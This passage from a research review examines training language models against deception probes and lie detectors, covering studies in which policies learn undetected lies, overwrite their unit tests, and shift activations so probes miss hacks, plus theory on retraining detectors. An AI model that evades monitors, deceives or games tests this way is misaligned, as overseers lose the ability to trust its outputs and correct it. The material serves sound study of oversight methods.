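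The effect of β also depends on how the software computes the penalty. Programs estimate the KL divergence from samples because they can't sum it over every possible response. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines the simplest estimate, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it to the loss gives an average gradient of zero, as if there were no penalty. Cundy and Gleave used this estimate and describe the penalty as part of the reward. The strong effect of β at a TPR of 68% suggests that the penalty worked as intended, but the same β could have a different effect in another program.

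The third complication is the reference model. Cundy and Gleave tuned it on the preferred responses, so changing the detector also changes the model to which the KL penalty ties the policy. Before this tuning, the original Llama model already lied in about 22% of its responses. The reference model's own undetected deception and the reward model's preference for undetected lies were both associated with more deception in the final policy, but in 12 of 14 sets of experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues could not distinguish the two effects.

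### Does scale help the detector or the evader?

Cundy and Gleave give reasons why training with a lie detector could make larger models either more honest or more evasive. A more accurate detector should favor honesty, and the probe's AUC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. But larger reward models should also need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses, which would favor evasion. Their GRPO runs covered only models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and showed no clear trend.

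Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the experiment to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They adjusted β during training so that every policy ended up at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from its reference model. At a detector TPR of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decline was statistically robust for Llama at TPRs of 80% or more.

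Cundy and Gleave's two expectations were both partly right. Detectors improved with scale, and at true positive rates up to 80%, larger reward models became better at favouring undetected lies. But the larger reference models were also more honest, which outweighed the change in the reward models. Before this training, the smallest models lied in about 80% of responses and the largest in fewer than 20%. The trend is encouraging, but it partly reflects how honest the models already were, so a large model that started out deceptive might not follow it.

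The follow-up also found a less abrupt switch between honesty and deception, and evidence that the original experiment undercounted lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave GPT-4o stricter instructions for judging responses. For one policy trained with a TPR of 70%, GPT-4o classed 57.5% of responses as deceptive under the original instructions and 74% under the new ones. A person reviewed the 33 responses on which the verdicts differed, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the stricter one in 28 cases. The verdicts differed less often for the model before training, so the undercount may be worst for the policies that best evade the detector.

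### Which lies the detector has to catch

Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors with a true positive rate above 90% on the relevant kind of data, preferring off-policy algorithms, keeping a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model, and checking the result with monitors that weren't used in the labelling. Their evidence supports the first three recommendations, but only for one dataset and for labellers who follow a fixed formula. Every comparison in that dataset pairs a truthful answer with a lie, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when labellers also have to choose between better and worse honest answers. On-policy methods also usually produce more capable models than off-policy ones, and developers of reasoning models often use weaker KL penalties (smaller β) than those that kept these policies honest.

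A detector can easily reach a high TPR if false positives don't matter. In standard SOLiD, false positives only add to the cost, because an expensive reviewer corrects them. A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, gives every flagged response a reward of −1, so a detector with a false positive rate of *f* lowers the average reward for a truthful answer from 1 to 1 − 2*f*. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, one policy trained this way at a TPR of 95% lied much more than the rest, and they thought false positives might be the cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this increase in lying, even with a false positive rate of about 50%. At that setting, truthful answers received an average reward of roughly 0 and lies received −0.97, so honesty still had the higher reward for a policy that hadn't found which lies the detector missed.

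False positives rise quickly when the detector's training data doesn't match the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a true positive rate of 90%, a probe trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses and 1.9% of honest Qwen responses. Probes trained on other datasets of true and false answers wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. At such rates, reviewing everything the probe flags would use up most of the savings.

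The TPR can also be much lower for the lies that matter most, those a model tells without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues had models write their own deceptive answers, usually by instructing them to deceive, but 271 of 2,979 lies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 122 of 2,928 from the 70-billion-parameter one came without such an instruction. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the smaller model and 2% from the larger. Many of these lies were subtle, and some disclosed nearly as much as the truthful answer, so Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But if a policy's natural lies are mostly of this kind, they earn an average reward of 1.73 in the smaller model and 1.94 in the larger, and the policy gets more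 reward from lying than from honesty without having to search for blind spots.

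## Do probes stay accurate when reinforcement learning optimizes against them?

Cundy and Gleave used their probe only before reinforcement learning began. Other researchers use the probe throughout training, so that its score for each response affects the policy's next update. Some of their probes stayed useful and others lost much of their accuracy. The theory suggests that the difference may come from how easily each policy could succeed honestly, whether the probe read the changing model or a fixed one, and how much of the reward depended on the probe.

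### A model that can overwrite its own tests

Wong and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 992 programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed the tests earned another 3. The model could also pass by hacking the tests, overwriting the function that ran them, but before training it tried this in 0.09% of responses. In preliminary runs from December 2025, with three runs per condition, the model hacked 79% of the test problems after 200 steps of training without a probe.

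Surprisingly, the trained models in those runs hacked 0% of the time when a probe with 80% accuracy set the penalty, but 15% of the time on average when a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy set it. The simulated monitor used the correct labels, except that it flipped a random 10% of the labels for hacks and 10% of those for honest responses.

Accuracy is misleading here because it doesn't distinguish between missed hacks and false alarms. The probe runs produced at most three hacks each among about 51,000 responses, so nearly all of the probe's mistakes must have been false alarms. The simulated monitor missed one hack in ten. A flagged hack received a reward of 0.5 and a missed one 3.5, so hacking averaged 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a failed honest attempt. Hacking therefore still brought a higher average reward on problems the model couldn't solve. The 15% also comes from a single run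 in which hacking increased sharply, so the comparison rests on very little data.

For their November 2026 paper, the researchers trained ten runs per condition for 400 steps. They had fitted the December probe to examples of test overwriting, but most of the new runs made detection harder by using a deception probe fitted to unrelated datasets. This probe had an AUC of 0.84 on coding responses. At its usual threshold, it caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of honest code. When it was used to set the penalty, the models in most runs still learned to hack, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original.

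### What a hack earns

The rewards explain part of this failure. When hacking took off, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. A flag cost 3 points, so the average rewards were

- honest attempt: 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 3 × false positive rate
- hack: 0.5 + 3 − 3 × true positive rate

Wong and colleagues make this calculation for the monitor with 90% accuracy. The other rows are inferences that extend it to their other monitors.

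| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest code flagged | Honest attempt earns | Hack earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1.55 | 3.50 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| Deception probe, usual threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.26 | 1.97 |
| Deception probe, lower threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 0.36 | 0.86 |

Honesty is the better choice only under the monitor with 90% accuracy. With the deception probe at its usual threshold, a hack gets 0.71 more reward than an honest attempt, even if the policy never discovers which hacks the probe misses. Open misbehaviour is worthwhile in this case because the expected penalty is smaller than the gain.

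Evasion still matters. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy left a similar gap of 0.75, but it suppressed hacking at least as well as the real probe. Its errors were random, so no kind of hack could earn more than 1.40 on average. The real probe's errors followed a pattern, and a policy that learned the pattern could raise the average reward for its hacks toward 3.50.

The calculation is only a rough guide. It implies that hacking still increases expected reward at the lower threshold, yet Wong and colleagues found that lowering the threshold to catch more hacks suppressed hacking more effectively. This may be because hacks are rare at first and false alarms are frequent, so the policy learns to avoid false alarms before it learns to hack.

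### Changes in the text and changes in the activations

The probe read the activations of the model being trained, so a response's score could change even if its text did not. To separate changes in the text from changes in the model, the researchers also ran the responses through the original model. In the Price equation, changes in the probe's scores on the original model measure selection, and the gap between its scores on the two models for the same text measures transmission, or representation drift.

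In every run with a probe penalty, the text changed first, as the policy began to produce hacks that the probe had been bad at recognizing from the start. The activations for a given text drifted later, once hacking was already common. On average, the probe scored the same text 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The drift was largest at the layer the probe read, smaller at a nearby layer and absent at a much earlier one.

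Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to shift its representations, although others dispute whether the policy evaded the probe or the probe became outdated. No gradient flowed through the probe in these runs, so the penalty could only affect the activations indirectly.

Drift also occurred in runs with no outbreak of hacking. The researchers fitted another probe, with an AUC of 0.983, to hacks from three unmonitored runs. They repeated the runs with the probe as a penalty, using the same random seeds and therefore the same order of training problems. The policies neither learned to hack nor drifted. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores for the same text fell by 0.32. These runs used somewhat easier problems than the main ones, which may have helped to prevent hacking.

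In one run, the deception probe, set to a low threshold, flagged about 60% of responses at the start of training. All of these were false alarms, since the policy never hacked. By the end the probe flagged almost nothing, but its true positive rate on a stored set of hacks had also fallen, from 89% to 48%. If the policy had later learned to hack, the probe would probably have missed about half of the hacks.

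When a detector often flags honest responses, training against it rewards even an honest policy for lowering its detector score, much as the college's higher threshold led qualified applicants to inflate their scores. The college's decisions stayed accurate, but in this run the change that kept honest code from being flagged also hid hacks from the detector.

### How much of the reward the probe controls

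Wong and colleagues measured the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. A relatively larger penalty was associated with less hacking (correlation of −0.65) and, more weakly, with more drift (correlation of magnitude 0.24). The policy hacked openly when the penalty was too weak to prevent it, but a strong penalty made a low probe score a goal in itself.

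The strongest penalty was proportional and worth up to twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of runs with this penalty, the policy ended up writing useless code that received little reward but avoided the penalty. In the run the researchers describe in detail, almost all the responses the probe had flagged were false alarms. These had made honest work less rewarding than useless code, which was neither honest work nor a successful hack.

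Screening, which drops flagged responses without penalizing them, prevented drift entirely when a probe flagged the responses. Once a response scores below the threshold, lowering its score further gains nothing, so the pressure on the policy is weaker. But hacks that the probe missed still received full reward, and in some runs the policy learned to use them.

In four of ten runs, the policy learned to hack even though the researchers used the true labels to remove every hack from training. They counted a response as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training, and rewarding them made overwriting more common.

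The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks. One was a medical chat task in which Qwen3-4B earned 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. The original probe penalty didn't reduce how often the model agreed with the patient's mistake. A version with easier questions, a lower threshold and screening cut the rate by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. The probe was weak, with an AUC of 0.65. Lowering the threshold raised its true positive rate from 18% to 75%, but the probe then flagged 48% of the honest answers. Because flagged answers are dropped rather than penalized, these false positives waste training data but don't punish honesty.

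In the other task, writing short biographies, the reward gave too much weight to detail and the policy learned to invent facts. The same changes reduced hacking by only 9 points here. The probe caught 68% of hacks in the data used to evaluate it beforehand, but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. In an earlier abstract, Wong and colleagues reported that better monitors cut hacking to 0% in these two tasks. In the November version, they report that some of the interventions returned hacking to its level before training.

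### When honest success is scarce

Based on the comparison of honesty, open misbehaviour and evasion, easier tasks should reduce the gain from cheating. In the coding task, an undetected hack earns 3 × (1 − the success rate) more than an honest attempt. This gain is 2.4 if the policy solves 20% of the problems and about 1.5 if it solves 49%.

Wong and colleagues tested this with training sets of the same size but different difficulty. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the hard set, where it had originally solved 20% of problems. On the easy set, where it had originally solved 49%, it learned to hack in only 60% of runs, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. The easier problems also reduced hacking when a probe or another language model set a penalty. To check that the easy set hadn't merely delayed hacking, the researchers extended those runs from 400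 to 800 steps, and the hacking rates barely changed.

The payoffs alone don't explain why 40% of the runs stayed honest, because an undetected hack still earned more on the easy set. Part of the reason may be that GRPO gives rare successes larger advantages. It strongly reinforces a hack that is the only success in its group, but on the easy set honest solutions more often succeed alongside the hack, which reduces its advantage. The policy can therefore learn to solve tasks honestly before it has hacked often enough to learn from it.

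Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed this process in two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They used similar programming problems and gave the models permission to rewrite the tests. Training went through three phases in all five runs of each model. For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but usually failed even their own versions. They then turned to solving the problems honestly. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, now in a way that guaranteed a pass, and this hacking became their main behavior.

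On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and did return. Easier problems differ in more than the amount of honest reward they provide, so Wu and Tang also varied that amount directly. At each step, they limited how many correct solutions among the 256 responses could contribute to the update. Lowering this limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase and made hacking return sooner in both models. A policy can thus stop solving honestly because training rewards too few honest solutions, even if it is no less capable of producing them.

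### A penalty based on a concept of shortcuts

Wu and Tang also tried to stop the hacking by using the model's activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker wanted to take a shortcut, none of them about programming. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a direction, and kept the other 20 to test it. A response's shortcut score measures how far its activations point in that direction. The score separated hacks from other responses with an AUC of 0.97.

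They built this score into the reward before GRPO computed the advantages. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which a response's score exceeds its group's average. In the version that worked best, the new reward for a response with positive *z* is

reward × (1 − α × σ(*z*))

where α sets the strength of the penalty and σ is the same squeezing function that a probe uses. Responses with a below-average score keep their full reward.

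Theetting of α, the penalty strength, matters a lot. A hack with a reward of 3.5 and a *z* of 1 keeps 0.94 when α is 1, which is still more than the 0.5 for a failed honest attempt, but ends up with −1.62 when α is 2. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2, and changed little at larger values. This fits the arithmetic, because σ(*z*) is at least 0.5 for any positive *z*, so with α = 2 every response above the average loses its entire reward.

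| Model | Hacking without penalty | Hacking with penalty | Problems solved without penalty | Problems solved with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

These are large improvements, and Wu and Tang measured hacking from what the code did, so a policy couldn't improve the figures just by evading the score. But the figures don't show how accurate the score remains. Wu and Tang recomputed the shortcut direction in models trained without the penalty and found it almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. They did not repeat this for models trained with the penalty, which would create pressure to change the direction.

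The penalty also compares responses only within their group. If every response to a problem is a hack, those with below-average scores keep their full reward, so training favours the hacks that look least like shortcuts. This may explain some of the remaining hacking, but nobody has tested it. The paper says the score is computed from the last token of the prompt, but all responses in a group share a prompt, so they would get identical scores and no penalty. Presumably the score is actually computed from part of the response.

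### Scoring on a frozen copy

Researchers can prevent drift from affecting the scores by applying the probe to a frozen copy of the original model, as Cundy and Gleave did. The main drawback is having to run a second model throughout training.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method at Goodfire to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They asked Gemma-3-12B for long factual answers, and two probes flagged claims in the answers that were probably false. They then prompted the policy to keep, correct or retract each flagged claim. Two more probes scored the corrections and retractions, and these scores were the main part of the reward. The researchers fitted the probes to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated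 $344,000 if Gemini had judged every response.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure has three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections and retractions into an answer while the policy was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
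- 13 points came from the claims that the policy successfully corrected or retracted.

Only the first part is a change in how the policy answers without help. Much of the second part comes from the monitoring itself, since the untrained model also hallucinated roughly 31% less with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The 58% figure also depends on generating 32 candidates for each correction and using the probes to help choose among them.

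Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among candidate corrections and retractions twice, once with the probes reading the frozen copy and once with them reading the trained policy, which tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. Gemini judged about the same share of the chosen corrections and retractions successful in both cases. The probes apparently still ranked the candidates correctly, even though training had optimized the policy against them.

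The test covers one training run and measures only the ranking of candidates, so the scores could all have become too high without changing the result. The probes also chose the best version only after a majority vote among the 32 candidates had decided whether to correct or retract. Gemini provided both the labels for the probes and the final verdicts, so its consistent errors could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

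Other results suggest that the policy learned the intended behaviour. Gemini judged more of its corrections and retractions successful as training went on. The policy still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so the drop in errors didn't come from making fewer claims.

This task was relatively easy to do honestly. To retract a claim, the policy only has to identify it and say that it isn't sure. Before training, Gemini judged 69% of the model's retractions to be correct, but only 15% of its attempts to supply the right fact. The researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 so that the policy would keep trying to correct its mistakes. They also had the frozen model check whether each response was readable and specific, and gave a reward of zero or less to any response that failed. This removed the most obvious ways of earning a high score without doing the task. Prasad and colleagues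 conclude that learning the task was easier for the policy than evading the probes, and that more optimization might change this.

Freezing the scoring model is also practical on a small budget. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small probes on a frozen language model predict whether a response meets each item on a checklist, and their outputs supply the reward. The labels for these probes cost about $2.43.

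### A probe as the only reward

For a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a probe without such safeguards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to combine a few given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, a task whose answers a simple program can check exactly. Their logistic-regression probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUC of 0.98, and they used its score as the entire reward.

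They did this once with a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning and once with a model that had only imitated examples. The table shows the probe's average score and the average score from the program, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a readable but wrong one.

| Step | Experienced model: probe | Experienced model: program | Less experienced model: probe | Less experienced model: program |
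|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The probe had learned to recognize a style of reasoning that usually accompanied correct answers. In the second run, the policy came to use this style in every response, whether or not the answer was right. The correlation between style and correctness fell from 0.32 in the experienced model, before training on the probe's score, to 0.03 in the second run's final model.

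Here the researchers ran the probe on a copy of the model, which they updated to the latest version after each round. These updates could make the scores drift between rounds, but the change in style alone would have made the scores inaccurate even if the copy had never been updated.

Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the program's, which limited the reward for a wrong answer to 0.1, however high the probe's score. The policy got 61% of its first answers right, compared with 58% when the reward came from the program alone, but the difference was not statistically significant in the more conservative of their two analyses. These results come from a student project with one task, a very small model and one run from each starting point. They show clearly that the failure can happen, but give little evidence of how often it would.

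### Why the results differ

| Study | Honest success | What the score read | Role of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, coding with the deception probe | Difficult: 20% of problems solved at the start | The model in training | Penalty as large as the main reward | Most runs hacked, and the probe's scores drifted |
| Wu and Tang | Difficult: 7% to 15% solved after training without access to the tests | The model in training | Could cancel or reverse the reward | Much less hacking, later accuracy of the score unknown |
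| Prasad and colleagues | Easier: the policy could retract a claim | A frozen copy | Main reward, with other checks | Ranking held up in one run |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Moderate, but unrewarded unless the probe recognized it | A copy refreshed each round | Entire reward | Probe and true accuracy diverged |

Differences in the amount of training don't explain the pattern. Prasad and colleagues trained on about 11.8 million corrections and retractions, over a hundred times as many responses as in one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, so Prasad and colleagues' policy had far more opportunities to find a flaw in the probes.

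The KL penalty may have contributed. It was very weak in the other three studies, which set β to 0.001. By the earlier formula, a response a million times rarer than the honest one receives an extra penalty of only 0.014, while a successful hack in the coding tasks receives a reward of 3.5. Prasad and colleagues set β to 0.02, which raises the extra penalty to 0.28, against a largest possible reward of 0.95. The comparison is rough because the studies normalize rewards differently and Prasad and colleagues replaced the reference model during training, which let the policy move further from the original.

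Even with a frozen copy, Cundy and Gleave's policies learned to write lies that the detector missed. No study here trained the same policy against the same probe with both live and frozen activations, so the effect of freezing is unknown. The evidence on the effect of honest success is stronger, because Wu and Tang limited correct solutions, which changed how much honest work was rewarded but kept the model, the problems and the opportunity to cheat the same.

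## What happens when the detector is retrained as the model changes?

A probe fitted before training can fail afterwards because the policy writes different responses, or because the same responses now produce different activations. Developers can refit the probe to the changed policy, but the policy then trains against the new probe and the data change again. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning, studies whether repeated retraining in loops like this one converges, and how good the predictor is if it does.

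### Predictions that change the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The framework adds a distribution map to ordinary machine learning. This maps a predictor's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying that predictor. The performative risk of θ is the predictor's average loss on D(θ).

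A predictor is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other predictor would do better on the data that result from deploying it, so refitting it on those data changes nothing. For Frankel and Kartik's designer, the weight of 0.68 was stable and 0.59 was optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable predictor if the data don't react too strongly. Three quantities matter.

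- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change. If two predictors' parameters are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce are at most ε*d* apart.
- The smoothness *L* limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data change.
- The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. The larger γ is, the less the minimum moves when the gradient changes.

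A change of *d* in the deployed predictor changes the retrained predictor by at most (ε*L*/γ) × *d*. If ε is below γ/*L*, this factor is less than 1, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting predictor. With *L* = 2, γ = 1 and ε = 0.3, the factor is 0.6, and ten rounds of retraining remove more than 99% of the initial distance to that point.

When the data react more strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is 0.5 or more, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever. A detector could cycle similarly if the policy dropped a trick each time the detector learned to catch it, then used it again once the detector had stopped catching it.

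Applying the theorem to a probe is an inference, and only part of the theorem carries over easily. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is strongly convex, so a developer can raise γ by raising that penalty. The developer would also have to measure ε for a policy in training, and ε could be large. The theorem also assumes that D(θ) depends only on the currently deployed predictor. But a policy in training keeps the changes that earlier probes caused, so the same probe could produce different data at step 100 and at step 1,000.

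### Stable detectors that are still poor

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey of the field also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers. A stable predictor produces data that never give a reason to replace it, even if a much better predictor exists.

*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) works out how much worse a stable predictor can be. In the paper's model, a prediction affects both the average outcome and how widely outcomes vary. Suppose predicting θ produces outcomes with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 + θ. Retraining arrives at θ = 1, which is correct on average, and stays there.

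| Prediction | Error in the average | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stable) | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 (optimal) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.13 |

The lower prediction is wrong on average but halves the total error, because it makes outcomes less variable. Retraining can't reach it, because each round is fitted to the current data, with its variation held fixed. In general, if raising the prediction by one unit raises the standard deviation of outcomes by *s* and their average by *m*, the error at the stable point is 1 + *s*²/(1 − *m*)² times the lowest possible error. If *s* is 1 and *m* is 0.5, it is five times the minimum.

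A penalty on large predictions can correct this. In the example, adding 3θ² to the squared error makes retraining settle at 0.25. To choose the right penalty, the designer has to know how the outcomes react, and Kabra and Patel leave estimating this during retraining to later work.

They also show that if each round uses the same number of new examples, retraining never quite reaches the stable point, because each round's sampling error affects the next round's data. When only the average reacts to the prediction, the remaining mean squared error is the ordinary sampling error divided by 1 − *m*². With *m* = 0.9, that is about five times the ordinary error. The remaining error goes away if each round collects more examples than the last, or if an increasingly strong penalty keeps each new predictor close to the previous one.

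A probe could be stable but useless. Suppose a policy lies in half of its responses, and its activations at the probe's layer look the same whether it is lying or not. The best probe then gives every response a score of 0.5, and refitting it on new responses gives the same probe. Lying doesn't increase the policy's penalty, so the policy has no incentive to change either. A developer who only checked whether the probe had stopped changing would not notice the problem.

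### A signal that the model can't move

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem covers only weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also recover something useful when feedback is strong. He assumes that once a predictor *f* is deployed, the average outcome for features *x* is

*a* *f*\*(*x*) + *b* *f*(*x*)

Here *f*\* is a stable signal, a part of the outcome that the predictor can't influence. Its strength is *a*, and the strength of the feedback from the predictor is *b*. In Hardt's example, the outcome is how long people watch a video. This depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform promotes videos it expects people to watch.

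In each round, retraining minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of δ × *f*(*x*)². Without the penalty, the best prediction would be the average outcome. The penalty divides that by 1 + δ, so

*f*(*t*+1) = (*a* *f*\* + *b* *f*(*t*)) / (1 + δ)

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by *b*/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges whenever the size of *b*, ignoring its sign, is less than 1 + δ, and it settles at

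*a* *f*\* / (1 + δ − *b*)

Retraining converges to a multiple of the stable signal, however weak that signal is. For example, if clicks depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on quality, retraining still ends up ranking by quality. If feedback is too strong for retraining to converge, increasing δ makes it converge.

Evasion of a probe acts like a negative *b*. This is an inference, but Hardt's formula allows any value of *b*. If the probe gives a high score to some pattern of activations, training makes misbehaviour with that pattern rarer, so the pattern is a weaker sign of misbehaviour in the next round. The table shows how three detectors change when they start from zero and *a* = 1, with each value given as a multiple of *f*\*.

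| Round | *b* = −0.5, δ = 0 | *b* = −2, δ = 0 | *b* = −2, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −5 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 11 | 0.23 |
| Limit | 0.67 | None | 0.2 |

With weak evasion, the detector settles at two thirds of the stable signal. With strong evasion and no penalty, it swings further with each retraining, and in every second round it ranks misbehaviour below honesty. With strong evasion and a penalty of δ = 2, it settles at 0.2 *f*\*. Its scores are small, but they put responses in the same order as *f*\* does, so the AUC is unaffected and the owner only has to lower the threshold. If *a* is zero, the detector may shrink to nothing or grow without limit, but it recovers no information about misbehaviour.

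The order of the scores is guaranteed only if feedback is equally strong for all features. Hardt's formula for varying feedback implies that the detector can lose accuracy. Suppose δ is 4 and two lies each have a stable signal of 1, but one can't be disguised (*b* = 0) and the other easily can (*b* = −4). They end up with scores of 0.20 and 0.11. An honest response with a stable signal of 0.6 and no feedback gets 0.12, so the detector scores it as more suspicious than the second lie. Strategic classification theory makes a similar prediction for lies that differ in manipulation cost.

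Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three consecutive detectors. In the last column, the detector changes by −0.22 between rounds 1 and 2 and by +0.15 between rounds 2 and 3. The ratio of these changes is −0.67, and multiplying it by 1 + δ gives −2, which is *b*. The update rule then gives the stable signal. This works even when retraining diverges, but only if *a* and *b* stay constant across rounds.

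His other remedy is to rescale the predictor to a fixed size after every round. He proves that when feedback is uniform, this recovers the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is. Rescaling wouldn't help against strong evasion. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, a detector that started at *f*\* would alternate between *f*\* and −*f*\*.

The main result assumes unlimited data and a predictor flexible enough to fit any pattern. Hardt extends it to linear and logistic regression, which covers the usual kind of probe, as long as the log-odds of misbehaviour are a linear function of the activations. The assumption most likely to fail is that deployment never produces features that couldn't occur before. The result still holds if the policy produces some activation patterns more or less often, but training can also create new patterns that the old data don't cover.

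### Where a probe's stable signal could come from

A representation that the policy needs to misbehave is one candidate, but only if its form doesn't change during training. The form stays fixed when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, but training can still push the policy toward lies that the probe scores low.

Fresh ground-truth labels are a better candidate, because the policy can't influence whether an answer matches a known fact or whether code passes a hidden test. Hardt's analysis of language models trained partly on their own output suggests how many of these labels a developer might need. In his setup, each round trains on a mix of real data and text generated by the latest model. If 10% of the data are real, each round removes 10% of the remaining error, so 22 rounds remove 90% of the initial error. The share of real data can even shrink over time, as long as the sum of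 the shares grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast.

The error falls much more slowly if developers keep all the old data. If they add the same mixture to it each round, the error after *t* rounds is proportional to *t*^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Using only the latest mixture halves the error in about seven more rounds.

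The same arithmetic would apply to a developer who labels most new responses with the current probe's verdicts and checks the rest against the truth. On this inference, checking even a small, steady share of responses would eventually correct the probe, though old labels from earlier probes would slow the correction. The checked responses would have to include every kind of response the policy now produces. If the developer checks only simple factual answers, a new kind of misleading omission could go uncorrected indefinitely.

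### Who moves first

In strategic classification, the designer publishes a rule and the agents respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic et al., 2021) points out that this order depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their emails once a week, the spammers move first, and a sensible spammer has to consider how the filter will react to the new emails.

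Both the designer and the agents can be better off this way. In one of the paper's examples, the designer fits a linear regression to predict an outcome. Agents can shift their features by up to 2 units to raise the prediction. Suppose the true relation between features and outcome has a strength of 1.

| Who moves first | Shift in features | Designer's avoidable loss | Agents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
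| Designer | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agents | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the designer reacts quickly, agents shift their features less, because a larger shift would make the designer put less weight on those features. The regression in this example has no constant term. If it had one, the designer could subtract a shift that is the same for everyone. But Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead in a logistic regression where only people with negative labels can change their features.

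Developers who train a policy against a probe control how often each is updated. If they freeze the probe, it moves first, and the policy can adapt to it throughout training. If they refit the probe after every policy update, the policy moves first. By analogy with strategic classification, frequent refits should discourage evasion, but that argument requires agents who anticipate the designer's reaction, and policy gradient updates don't account for future refits. Frequent refits could still help by leaving the policy less time to benefit from each method of evasion.

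### Refitting a probe after every update

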